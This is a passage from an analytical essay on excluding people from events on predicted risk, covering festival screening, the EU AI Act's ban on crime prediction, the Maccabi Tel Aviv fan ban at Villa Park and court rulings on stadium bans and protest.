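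The man who posted the threat has a 10 per cent chance of storming the stage. Applicants flagged by the screen have an average chance of 9 per cent, so if the nineteen-year-old is flagged, she is about as risky as he is. If only accuracy mattered, the organiser should treat the two almost identically. Yet most people would find it much easier to justify refusing him. Thomson and Enoch can explain this by the kind of evidence the organiser has about each of them. But the man is also at fault for posting a threat, and on Ferzan's account of self-defence that might be enough to explain the difference. So the comparison counts against looking only at probabilities, but it doesn't show that the evidence against him is better.

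Thomson's test gives the organiser another reason to record why stewards ejected the man, because standing on a chair has no causal connection to throwing bottles.

Friendship is the hardest ground to classify. If the woman's friends start a fight, she might join in to defend them, and the friendship would then be a cause in Thomson's sense. Or she might always go home early. Munch and Knudsen's point about groups helps here. Friends who planned the fight together acted as a group, and if she was in on the plan, that is evidence about her. An ordinary circle of friends has no shared plan, so what two of them did in the spring is weak evidence about a third.

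Oddly, both theories about treating people as individuals sometimes allow a host to rely on age and postcode. Even if an organiser can't reasonably find out more about each of 10,000 applicants, it needs to check only those it is about to refuse. Spending ten minutes on each of the 438 people the screen flags, to see whether they had come before and behaved, would take 73 hours, which is manageable for a festival. The check might find nothing about first-time applicants, and Douglas's objection would remain that the organiser is predicting a moral failure from facts they aren't responsible for.

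### Traits that track race or poverty

A postcode can stand in for race or poverty even if neither appears on the application form. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 300 of them live in one town, along with 100 other applicants. Refusing everyone from that town excludes 30 per cent of the minority applicants and about 1 per cent of the rest, whether or not the organiser chose the town because of race.

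The log may also be wrong about the town. Suppose two towns each send 1,000 people, and 20 from each throw something. If stewards watch the first group more closely and catch 60 per cent of its throwers but only 30 per cent of the second's, the log will show twelve incidents for the first town and six for the second. The first town will look twice as dangerous, though its people behaved no worse. Records of past ejections have the same flaw, so excluding people based on their conduct can also be biased.

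Eidelson thinks respecting people as individuals can require a decision-maker to take race into account. If bias has distorted the evidence about someone, ignoring race means misjudging what she has done. A fair organiser might therefore compare how its stewards treated different groups, and give less weight to ejections of people from a group the stewards watched more closely.

It is less clear what is wrong with an accurate proxy. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an employer who passes over a well-qualified young woman because women more often leave work to raise children. She has never considered leaving, and asks not to be judged by her group. The US Supreme Court has often sided with people like her. In *Powers v Ohio* (1991), it held that prosecutors may not use race to predict whether a juror will be biased. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that such predictions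 only reflect the sympathies groups tend to have and dishonour nobody.

Eidelson separates two claims that he thinks the Court treats as one. A prediction based on race can be disrespectful in itself, if it takes the place of considering what the person has chosen to do. It can also be disrespectful because society understands it that way, as with a rude gesture. The second claim helps to explain why few people are insulted when insurers charge young drivers more, while refusing someone a festival ticket because of race would be an outrage even if the statistics were sound. Using a postcode that everyone knows as a poor or minority neighbourhood can carry the same insult.

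In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits rules that look neutral but put people of one race at a particular disadvantage, unless the host can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act doesn't protect people from discrimination for being poor, so a host whose rule mainly excludes poor white applicants is much less likely to break it.

### The European Union's ban on some crime predictions

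Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban rests on the principle that people should be judged by their actual behaviour, and links it to the presumption of innocence.

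According to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Two days later the European Commission published guidelines, which Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes as non-binding. The guidelines' examples of personal characteristics include nationality, place of birth, place of residence and level of debt, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. A police force that used AI to score people's risk of committing crimes from age and postcode alone would therefore break the law.

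The word "solely" limits the ban, which doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The guidelines give the example of a system that picks out someone in a crowd whose behaviour suggests they are preparing a crime, as long as a person then meaningfully assesses the result. They also require any extra information to be real, substantial and meaningful, so that nobody can escape the ban by adding a token fact. Systems under this exception still count as high-risk and need safeguards, including human oversight.

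The ban doesn't stop police from using AI to predict administrative offences, or to predict crime in particular places as long as it doesn't profile individuals. The Act also doesn't cover national security, and it doesn't stop an officer from applying the same profile by hand.

The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. After an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that the tool used outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discriminating. A tool like this would normally consider past convictions, so it probably doesn't predict "solely" from a profile and could have all these faults without breaching Article 5(1)(d).

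Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* reports that the ban generally doesn't apply to companies that profile people in the ordinary course of business to protect their own interests, even if they happen to uncover a risk of crime. The ban can apply when the law gives a company public powers, when the police ask the company to make predictions for them, or when the company is legally required to assess the risk of crime, as banks are with money laundering. A Belgian festival could therefore use AI to screen people by age and postcode for its own purposes without breaching this article, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply. The screening could become illegal if the police asked the festival to score ticket-holders' risk of committing crimes on the same basis.

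## Banning a whole group: visiting football supporters

Before some football matches, the authorities ban all of the visiting team's supporters. The only fact they use against each person is which club he or she follows, so these bans raise the problems of group evidence in their plainest form.

### How collective bans work

UEFA, which runs the European club competitions, normally requires the home club to set aside 5 per cent of its seats for visiting supporters. Public authorities can override this by forbidding the sale of those tickets, forbidding the supporters to travel, or advising the home club to cut the allocation to zero. In September 2025 the prefect of Naples, who represents the Italian government there, forbade Napoli to sell tickets to people living in Frankfurt before a match against Eintracht Frankfurt. Taken literally, the order applied to Napoli fans living in Frankfurt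 but not to Eintracht fans living in other cities, such as Mainz.

Supporters often hear about a ban too late to do much about it. In December 2023 the French authorities gave Sevilla's supporters two days' notice of a ban from a match in Lens. After an appeal, they lifted it a few hours before kick-off, too late for anyone who had cancelled a flight.

The best guide to how widespread these bans are is the Council of Europe's *Report on the questionnaire on collective bans against away football supporters* (2025). The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its questionnaire, which covered the 2021/22 or 2022/23 season, found that 22 of 34 countries had no collective bans in their legislation and relied on individual sanctions instead. The summary doesn't show how often the other twelve use collective bans. Football associations, leagues and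 players' bodies opposed them.

A country without a special law can also have a collective ban, because a club may follow official safety advice. This is rare in Britain, and Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, called it "highly unusual" in a statement in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026).

### The decision at Villa Park

Bradley was talking about a Europa League match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, at Villa Park in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes how West Midlands Police came to recommend a ban.

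In early September the force received intelligence, which it rated highly, about local tension and calls to protest. Some people were urging others to "arm themselves". The war in Gaza had led to two years of protests in Birmingham, and Legia Warsaw supporters had caused serious disorder at Villa Park in 2023. Even so, the force at first planned for the visitors to attend. One option was a "bubble", in which police keep visiting fans apart from home fans and local residents.

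The plan changed after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Dutch official accounts broadly agree that some Maccabi fans caused disorder of a kind familiar from other hardcore football groups, and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. The Dutch commanders said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. They later told the committee that they had been referring to the confrontation between the two sides, not just the Maccabi fans' behaviour. Nobody recorded the call, and the British officer disposed of his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email.

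Birmingham City Council takes advice on such matches from a safety advisory group, a panel that includes the police and, in this case, some councillors. On 7 October the police told the group to expect protests and possible disorder by Maccabi fans. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and a senior officer sent one on 10 October. On 16 October, after another police briefing, the group advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters any tickets.

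The Prime Minister called the ban "the wrong decision" the same day. A minister told the Commons that whether the fans could come would not depend on resources, and that nobody should be excluded from public life "because of who they are", according to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv FC*. The chair then asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the ban on 24 October. The ban stood, and policing the match cost about £2 million even without the visiting supporters.

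### The errors in the police report

Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined the evidence at the Home Secretary's request. His preliminary findings, published in January 2026 as *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), listed eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| Police report of 24 October | What Cooke found |
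|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200; they had mentioned 5,000 for an Israel match in Paris |
| More than 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
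| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

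A police interviewee told Cooke that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had twice told MPs that the force hadn't used AI for this. He corrected himself in a letter on 12 January, and the committee accepted that his staff had not told him. Looking up West Ham's fixtures would have exposed the mistake. But some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report.

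The police wrote the document containing all eight errors after the group had first advised a ban, so the group's advice on 16 October can't have relied on the invented match. Some of the other claims had already appeared in the letter of 10 October, which said that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. The committee believes that some of the letter's contents also came from an AI search. Cooke found the spoken briefings of 7 and 16 October largely accurate, but thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

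Cooke put the recommendation down partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The police consulted only the Dutch, for example, and apparently not forces in other countries that had dealt with Maccabi's supporters more recently. Leaving aside the invented match, the seven errors on Cooke's list also all made the disorder or the fans look worse. If mistakes were equally likely to go in either direction, that would happen by chance only once in 128 times. But the list isn't complete, and an inspector looking for exaggeration would naturally pick out such cases.

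Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation. But the force did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had made the recommendation, although a representative of a national Jewish security charity had warned that a ban would feel like an attack on Jews.

### What later inquiries concluded

The committee agreed that the risk was real and that confirmation bias had distorted the police's view of the fans. It criticised the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on very little evidence. It also could not rule out political influence, since the group included councillors who had campaigned against the match.

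The committee did not conclude that the ban was right. It complained that the advisory group had failed to ask whether a ban was proportionate, but it didn't answer that question itself. *The Prohibition of Maccabi Tel Aviv Supporters from the UEFA Europa League* (Dickson and Hirsh, 2026) reports that the committee thought the ban proportionate to the risk, but none of the committee's published conclusions makes that judgement.

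Dickson and Hirsh conclude that the ban was unjustified and that ordinary policing would probably have been enough. Durham University notes that the London Centre for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism, which Hirsh runs, commissioned and published the work. Dickson and Hirsh argue convincingly that the police never showed milder measures to be inadequate. Their view that such measures would have worked is also a prediction, and the ban made it impossible to test.

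The former Special Branch officer Chris Hobbs thinks the ban was unfair but justified. Hobbs (2026), in *Viewpoint*, lists the groups that might have turned up if the Maccabi fans had come:

- local young men determined to confront them
- a much larger pro-Palestinian protest
- supporters of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson
- Villa's own hooligans, some of whom had attacked Celtic fans inside the ground that January

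Hobbs had suggested flying the visiting supporters in on the day and taking them to and from the ground by coach, but doubts that this was practical. The protests on the night involved nothing worse than abuse.

Maccabi's supporters were allowed to attend a match in Stuttgart in December 2025, which offers a weak test of the forecast. Hobbs reports that UEFA fined the club £20,000 for the supporters' racist and discriminatory behaviour and gave it a suspended one-match ban on travelling fans, but mentions no violence. Their behaviour suggests some of them would have behaved badly in Birmingham too. The match doesn't show what would have happened there, though, because Stuttgart may have had fewer people who wanted to fight them.

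As of 26 August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, was still conducting a separate investigation of Guildford (now retired), a serving senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and of two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and failed to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The watchdog says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, but that can be true only of the group's second look at the question.

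### Refusing the many for what a few may do

Suppose that 1,000 Maccabi supporters would have travelled to Birmingham and that 50 of them would have attacked someone. The ban would then have kept out 19 harmless people for every disrupter, nearly twice the ratio for the festival's screen. A collective ban flags everyone in the group, so it misses none of the group's disrupters, but its positive predictive value is only the group's base rate, here 5 per cent.

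The police gave a more alarming figure. They reported that 500 to 600 of the 2,800 Israeli fans in Amsterdam, about one in five, had gone looking for trouble. That is enough for a collective ban under the 10 per cent threshold used for the festival's screen, but not under the 25 per cent threshold that applies if a bubble would have averted two-thirds of the harm. The police report overstated the fans' part in the violence, but even on its figure the case for the ban depended on showing that a bubble wouldn't work.

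Police in the host city often don't know the visiting supporters and can't pick out the dangerous ones, which defenders of collective bans can cite in their favor. But the visiting club and the police in its own country usually know more. European police forces already share information through a network of national football information points, and the Council of Europe recommends building on it. A host could ask the visiting club to sell named tickets only to supporters with no record of violence.

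Defenders of a ban can also argue that a crowd is more dangerous than its members. Peaceful supporters give violent ones somewhere to hide, and a thousand people in the same colours are easier to find and attack than ten. This is a better argument, because adding up each person's risk would miss this danger. But it supports selling fewer tickets before it supports selling none, because police can escort 300 people more easily than 1,000.

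Visiting supporters have usually been allowed into matches in England, even after serious trouble. Mark Roberts, who leads football policing nationally, reminded the committee of the 2008 UEFA Cup final in Manchester, where disorder involving supporters of the Scottish club Rangers left 39 police officers injured. Rangers fans still travelled to the club's next match in the city, in 2010.

Like a ban based on a forecast, UEFA's suspended ban on Maccabi's travelling fans would exclude innocent people if enforced. But supporters can avoid the suspended ban by behaving, which they can't do with a forecast-based ban, and the peaceful ones have a reason to restrain the others.

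### Refusing people because others may attack them

Much of the danger at Villa Park came from people who wanted to confront the visitors. Dickson and Hirsh think this matters more than anything else in the case. They write that excluding Maccabi's supporters may have been justified if they were the main risk, but that the ban risked punishing those under threat if the main risk came from people who wanted to attack them.

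English law has an old precedent on this, *Beatty v Gillbanks* (1882). That year, the Salvation Army marched through the seaside town of Weston-super-Mare, where a hostile crowd calling itself the Skeleton Army had attacked its earlier processions. A police sergeant told William Beatty, who was leading the march, to stop. He refused, and magistrates found that he and his companions had taken part in an unlawful assembly and bound them over to keep the peace. The High Court overturned the order because the marchers' purpose was lawful and their opponents had caused the disturbance. Mr Justice Field found no authority for convicting a man for a lawful act just because he knew it might lead someone else to break the law.

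There are good moral reasons for the rule. A host's duty to protect the people inside justifies putting the risk on whoever creates the danger, here the attackers. People can make themselves liable to exclusion, but not merely by being a target. And if threats succeed in getting people excluded, those who made them will have good reason to make more. Suppose the festival organiser learns that a gang plans to attack ticket-holders from one town. Cancelling and refunding their tickets might prevent a fight that weekend, but the gang would learn that it could get people from other towns excluded in the same way.

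The case for exclusion is even weaker if opponents plan only to protest. Protest is lawful, and visitors have no right to be protected from it, so there may be nothing for a ban to prevent.

But *Beatty v Gillbanks* doesn't settle what the police should have done in Birmingham. Magistrates in that case had treated people as lawbreakers, whereas Maccabi's supporters only lost the chance to buy a ticket. Irish judges also qualified the rule a year later, in *O'Kelly v Harvey* (1883). They held that a magistrate could break up a lawful meeting if he reasonably believed that its opponents would attack it and that there was no other way to keep the peace.

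Hobbs's experience shows why police want that exception. As a young constable he was on duty in Southall, a largely Asian part of west London, when a senior officer tried and failed to get an election meeting of the far-right National Front cancelled. In the disorder that followed, more than 100 officers were injured and a demonstrator, Blair Peach, died. Two years later a concert attended by far-right skinheads led to another riot there. The officers and residents hurt in such disorder did not agree to the risk, so it isn't enough to say that the visitors are adults and may accept the danger.

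Southall also differs from a football match because the National Front came to campaign against people like those who lived there, while most away supporters come to watch a game. A group that sets out to provoke its hosts has a weaker claim to protection, though it isn't responsible for everything its opponents choose to do. The Maccabi case lies between the two, because a few supporters had behaved provocatively in Amsterdam and the rest had only been in the same city.

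The force should at least have been open about which danger it had in mind. It told the committee that the main risks included violence by Maccabi supporters, and its press release on 16 October cited their record in Amsterdam without mentioning that they might be attacked. Officers heard in a video briefing that the decision was about the fans' behaviour. According to Cooke, the force said it had left out the other risks to avoid raising tension locally. That reason is understandable, but it meant that the supporters publicly took the blame for a danger that others had helped create. Nathan counts a hardship as punishment if the community takes it as condemnation. On that account, the announcement did more than the ban itself to make the exclusion a punishment.

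### The Council of Europe's conditions for an exception

Ten days before the first decision on Villa Park, a Council of Europe committee adopted *Recommendation Rec(2025)1 on the use of collective bans against away football supporters* (2025). The non-binding text is addressed to governments that have joined the Council's convention on safety at sports events. It asks them to put individual accountability first and to consider a collective ban only as a last resort, where there is "clear, recent, and objective evidence" that public order requires one and no other measure could manage the threat. It also asks them to consult clubs and supporters early, publish their reasons, announce any ban in time for people to change their plans, and let those affected challenge it.

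Based on Cooke's findings, the Villa Park ban would have failed several of these tests. The main evidence was eleven months old and partly wrong. The police drew up their fullest account of that evidence after the decision, and they hadn't shown that a bubble would fail. Under the text, states should also define who may impose a ban and by what procedure. In Birmingham, the police commissioner said the decision belonged to the advisory group, the group deferred to the police, and the Home Secretary said she couldn't override the force's assessment.

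In September 2026 UEFA, European Football Clubs, European Leagues and the supporters' organisation Football Supporters Europe jointly endorsed the recommendation. Under their version, set out in UEFA's *European football unites to limit collective bans against away supporters* (2026), authorities would have to show, with documented evidence, that no less restrictive measure could deal with the risk. UEFA's own penalties don't always meet the standard it now recommends, since a suspended ban on all of Maccabi's travelling fans doesn't focus on "the individuals responsible".

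The argument for individual accountability is partly about fairness and partly practical. The Council of Europe says that punishing many people for the acts of a tiny number "breeds a sense of injustice" and damages relations between supporters and the authorities. It gives no figures, but the Dutch observations of heavy policing at Euro 2000 are consistent with this. The Council also thinks that electronic tickets and cameras make collective bans less necessary because they can identify offenders.

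This works better inside a stadium than outside it. In Amsterdam much of the trouble was in the city centre, some of it the day before the match, and an electronic ticket doesn't identify a man who pulls down a flag in the street. More cameras would help, but everyone in the city would lose some privacy so that visiting supporters could be let in. The questionnaire report had also suggested facial recognition, but the recommendation, five months later, mentions only tickets and cameras.

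Authorities also have a reasonable argument for keeping collective bans available in exceptional cases. States have a duty to protect spectators and residents, as the recommendation itself acknowledges. Police will sometimes learn of a serious threat a few days before a match, without names and too late to bring in enough officers. A ban may then be the only safe choice, and most supporters lose one evening and the money they spent on travel. Those who have done nothing wrong have as strong a case for a refund as the woman whose friends fought at another festival.

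But a ban on tickets doesn't necessarily keep people away. In March 2023 Eintracht Frankfurt supporters clashed with police in Naples although the Italian authorities had banned them from the match. In January 2025, after France banned Feyenoord's supporters from a match in Lille, police arrested 17 of them and turned back another 64 at the border. Supporters who travel despite a ban have no allocated stand, official coaches or escort, and they are unlikely to be the most peaceful. An authority that wants an exception therefore needs to compare the ban with a managed visit, taking into account the supporters who would defy the ban.

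## What evidence and what hearing courts have demanded

Sir Andy Cooke published the errors in the Villa Park report two months after the match, too late for anyone excluded to attend. A host that has to defend its prediction to someone else is more likely to catch such errors before the event. Courts in several countries have decided what that defence must contain. A German case is the closest to a festival organiser's situation because the host was a private football club.

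### The supporter banned until June 2008

In 2006 a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter went to an away match against MSV Duisburg. Afterwards he was in a group of Bayern supporters that clashed with Duisburg supporters, and people were injured and property damaged. The police held about fifty people to identify them, and the public prosecutor began investigating him on suspicion of rioting. At the local police chief's suggestion, Duisburg banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008, which it could do because the clubs authorise one another to impose nationwide bans.

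The prosecutor later dropped the case under section 153 of the code of criminal procedure, which covers minor offences where any guilt would be slight. Duisburg kept the ban in place without hearing him, and Bayern expelled him and cancelled his season ticket. He sued and lost in three courts, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2018) then rejected his complaint on 11 April 2018, almost ten years after the ban had ended.

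The judges agreed to hear the case that late because a stadium ban will nearly always expire before a lawsuit ends. They also accepted that his entry on the national list, which clubs pass on to the police, could still damage his reputation.

### Why a club needs a reason

German owners, like English ones, can normally choose whom they deal with, and the court found that private people have no general constitutional duty to treat others equally. But it held that a host who opens an event to a large audience without distinguishing between individuals may not exclude particular people "without factual reasons" if exclusion would considerably affect their ability to take part in social life.

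The supporter had relied partly on the general freedom to do as one likes. The court replied that this freedom protects citizens from the state, so a government that bars people from stadiums must show that the bar is proportionate. But the freedom doesn't normally override a private owner's property rights. The supporter could complain of unequal treatment, since Duisburg had let in thousands of other people without asking who they were.

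This is a good answer to the argument from ownership. A woman giving a birthday party picks each guest, so nobody can ask why she left out a particular cousin. A club that sells tickets to anyone with the money has already shown that it doesn't mind who comes, so anyone it turns away can fairly ask what is different about him. The shopping centre in Wellingborough would probably have needed a factual reason under the German rule. A single festival might not, since missing one weekend hardly cuts anyone off from social life, but ten festivals that share a ban list might.

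### Suspicion and proven facts

The supporter's main complaint was that Duisburg had banned him on mere suspicion. The court held that a club doesn't have to prove an offence, or any unlawful behaviour, because it is responsible for the safety of players and spectators and has a legitimate interest in undisturbed matches. The club needs only well-founded concerns about future disturbances, but these must rest on "specific and proven facts of sufficient weight", not on its own nervousness.

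While the investigation was open, its existence justified the ban. Prosecutors may open an investigation only if facts point to an offence, and clubs rarely have better evidence than prosecutors do. A club may therefore act at once, but it has to check that the accusation is plausible and not plainly arbitrary or mistaken.

Once the prosecutor had dropped the case, nobody could presume that the supporter had committed an offence, so the club needed other facts to justify the ban. The court accepted as sufficient that he knowingly spent time with groups prone to violence and that those groups had committed serious violence. It stressed that it was not upholding the ban merely because he had failed to prove his innocence.

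The reason for dropping a case matters. HWR Berlin (2026), a Berlin university that publishes a digest of police law, reports a December 2025 ruling that the police may keep a case on file as long as some initial suspicion remains. That suspicion disappears if there was no offence or if the suspect can't be the culprit, but it can survive a decision to drop the case under section 153. If the prosecutor had found that the police had confused the supporter with somebody else, Duisburg would have had no grounds left for the ban.

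The court answers the complaint that the ban rested only on suspicion, but it doesn't really answer the underlying worry that the remaining facts were mostly about other people. Suppose five of the fifty people held in Duisburg would have fought at another match. Even if the club proved beyond doubt that all fifty were there, each would still have only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Stricter proof would not raise that chance, and the court set no minimum for it. The court also approved the lower court's view that judges should apply "no overly strict standards" when reviewing a club's concerns.

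The constitutional court leaves the weighing of competing interests to the civil courts and intervenes only if they have badly misunderstood a fundamental right, so it did not decide whether it would have banned him.

### The duty to investigate, hear and explain

A club that needs factual reasons must make a reasonable effort to find out the facts. The court therefore held that a club must in principle hear people before banning them, and must give its reasons if they ask, so that they can go to court. In justified cases it may ban first and hear the person afterwards. The judges explained that such bans have a "factually punitive effect", a more candid description than the English judges gave of Carl Gough's banning order.

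Duisburg had not heard the supporter before banning him, yet he lost on this point as well. The court noted that the clubs' guidelines had since introduced a right to a hearing, and that he had been able to put his side in the civil courts. Later supporters gained from his case, but the civil proceedings could hardly have let him into a single match, because the first court gave judgment in March 2008, three months before the ban expired, and the others ruled after it had ended.

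### Germany's rules and the dispute of 2026

Nationwide stadium bans in Germany still rest on an agreement among the clubs. According to *Information zu bundesweit wirksamen Stadionverboten*, issued by the German Football Association (DFB) for the 2026/27 season, every club in the top four men's leagues and the top two women's leagues must consent in writing before the season starts. Each club also supplies a map of the area it controls, so that banned people know where they may stand.

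The DFB's *FAQ* sets out the rules in 2021. A breach of stadium rules could bring a local ban, and violence or serious damage normally brought a nationwide one. Bans lasted between one week and 36 months, or up to 60 months for repeated serious cases. The person had two weeks to reply in writing, normally before the ban began, and could later apply to have it lifted early. Behaviour on a train to the match could also lead to a ban, as could fights rival groups arranged in a field or a wood.

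The DFB calls these bans preventive, but when clubs decide how long a ban lasts, they consider how serious the incident was, as they would for a penalty, and whether the person is sorry. A critique of the 2014 guidelines, published on the website of the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, argued that a ban works as a punishment for the people banned.

Politicians wanted stricter and more uniform bans. After a summit in October 2024, the Sportministerkonferenz, the conference of state sports ministers, backed plans for a central, independent commission. Members of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, later asked why, in December 2025, the interior ministers had dropped or postponed central decision-making. In March 2026 the clubs received a draft under which they would still make the decisions, but a central office could give them instructions and, as a last resort,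 act in their place.

The draft would have required clubs to impose a ban in the listed cases, including when prosecutors had only opened an investigation. VfL Osnabrück's *Lila-Weiße Positionierung zur Neufassung der Stadionverbotsrichtlinie* (2026), written with the club's supporters' groups, objects that investigations often open early and close late, so bans would often come too soon. Osnabrück's own ban commission had been working for almost five years and had suspended some bans on probation. Twenty-five clubs signed Hertha BSC's *Offener Brief an den Deutschen Fußball-Bund*, an open letter demanding that no club ban anybody until the criminal case is over. They called bans based only on an open investigation an unconstitutional prejudgement.

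That last claim is hard to reconcile with the 2018 decision, which allows such bans. The clubs have a better argument against making the bans compulsory. The court let clubs rely on prosecutors partly because each club would still check whether the accusation was plausible, and a club that must impose the ban has little reason to check.

Osnabrück also points out that a supporter who explains himself to the club may incriminate himself, because the police can summon the people who heard him as witnesses. The DFB answered in 2021 that nobody has to reply. Staying silent protects him in the criminal case, but the club then decides without hearing his side, so an early hearing helps an accused supporter less than it seems to. The club could reduce the problem by asking only about the future, such as whether he would accept a seat away from his group.

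In June 2026, Medienservice Sachsen, the Saxon government's press service, reported that the state interior ministers regarded the DFB's new central office for supervising and reviewing bans as progress. Tageblatt's *Stadionverbote* (2026) reports that they also wanted clubs to check people properly at the entrance to enforce the bans. In *Dialog statt Repression* (2026), the Left party's parliamentary group, Fraktion Die Linke im Bundestag, instead called for an end to preventive stadium bans.

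### Protesters on a coach

Public authorities that act on predictions have sometimes had to meet a much stricter test. In March 2003 Jane Laporte took a coach from London to a demonstration against the Iraq war at RAF Fairford, an air base in Gloucestershire. Police stopped three coaches carrying about 120 people a few miles short of the base. They found masks, helmets and home-made shields, and linked some of the passengers to the Wombles, an anarchist group. They then escorted nearly everyone on the two-and-a-half-hour journey back to London without letting them off on the way.

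In *R (Laporte) v Chief Constable of Gloucestershire* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled unanimously against police who had turned back coaches carrying protesters. Officers may act to prevent a breach of the peace, which roughly means violence, only when they reasonably believe it is about to happen. The senior officer had decided that no breach was imminent when the police stopped the coaches. The chief constable argued that the police could take steps milder than arrest earlier, but the judges applied the same test to those steps. The police had to justify turning the coaches back because doing so interfered with free speech and assembly.

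The judges also thought the decision premature and indiscriminate. A large police force was waiting at Fairford and could have dealt with anyone who turned violent there. Lord Bingham considered it wholly disproportionate to stop Laporte from protesting because some of her companions might break the peace later.

Requiring imminence makes predictions more accurate, because people reveal more about their intentions as the moment approaches. At the fence, the police could have seen who put on a helmet and who held up a banner. On the coach, they had a pile of equipment that any of the 120 passengers might have owned. But waiting takes many officers, and some of them may get hurt. A festival could not operate under this rule, because a disruption in August is not imminent when the organiser answers applications in the spring.

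Laporte won her case and the supporter in the German case lost his, though both had been in the company of people whom the police considered violent. One difference is that the supporter was with the Bayern group when it was violent, whereas nobody on the coaches had yet done anything at Fairford. The woman whose friends fought at another festival is closer to Laporte on this point, because she was not there when they fought.

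### Students who would not promise

*Healy v James* (1972) began when students at a state college in Connecticut applied to form a chapter of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a left-wing group. Some chapters elsewhere had occupied buildings and disrupted classes. A college committee asked the students whether they could imagine interrupting a class, and they answered that it was impossible to say. The committee still voted to approve the chapter, but the college president, F. Don James, refused to recognize it, so the group could not meet in college buildings or use the noticeboards.

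The US Supreme Court held that once the students had applied properly, the college had to justify refusing them. Neither James's dislike of their philosophy nor a connection with the national SDS was enough. Predicted disruption could justify refusal if the college had evidence, and not just a general fear of trouble, that this group posed "a substantial threat of material disruption". Justice Powell, who wrote the opinion, found no substantial evidence of that in the record.

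The students' answers show that a refusal to promise proves little. Someone who says she can't rule out interrupting a class may be planning to do so, or may just dislike the question. The Supreme Court instead let the college require groups to agree in advance to obey reasonable campus rules, and it sent the case back partly because nobody had established whether these students would agree. An organiser could likewise ask the man who threatened to storm the stage to confirm in writing that he will stay off it. A liar would sign, so his signature would prove little, but a refusal would give the organiser a specific fact to rely on.

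### A speaker refused a visa

States demand far less evidence at the border. The American commentator Candace Owens planned a speaking tour of Australia for November 2024, and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, refused her a visa. Under the Migration Act, applicants fail the character test if there is "a risk" that they would incite discord in the Australian community or a segment of it. Burke relied on her past remarks about Muslims, Jews, Black people and others. He thought her presence would increase the effect of such remarks, even though Australians could already hear her online.

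Owens argued that this part of the Act breached the freedom of political communication that Australian judges find implied in the constitution. In October 2025 the High Court unanimously rejected her challenge. It read "incite discord" narrowly, requiring discord that harms the community and not just an argument. On that reading, it found the restriction on political speech justified.

The required likelihood remained very low. Parliament had changed "significant risk" to "risk" in 2014, and under government guidance any chance that is more than minimal or remote is enough. The minister needed only to reasonably suspect that Owens failed the test and to be satisfied that refusing her was in the national interest. Ministers may use this power before hearing the applicant, who can then ask them to revoke the refusal. To win in court, Owens had to show a legal error, and evidence that her tour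 would probably have been peaceful would not have helped her.

| | How likely the trouble must be | Facts required | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German stadium bans | Enough for a well-founded concern | Specific, proven and weighty, but no offence | The club |
| *Laporte* | About to happen, on a reasonable belief | Signs of an imminent breach of the peace | The police |
| *Healy* | A substantial threat of material disruption | Evidence about this group's likely conduct | The college |
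| Owens | A risk | Enough for a reasonable suspicion | Owens had to show that the minister erred in law |

Part of the variation makes moral sense because, as with the festival's threshold, a smaller chance of harm is enough when the feared harm is greater or the refused person loses less. Laporte lost the chance to protest in her own country, while a foreign speaker has no right to enter Australia. But the people who wanted to hear Owens, most of them Australians, lost something too. Reading "discord" narrowly raises how serious the feared harm must be, but not how likely it must be. Nearly any famous and provocative speaker carries more than a remote chance of causing harmful discord somewhere, so in practice the rule leaves the choice to the minister.

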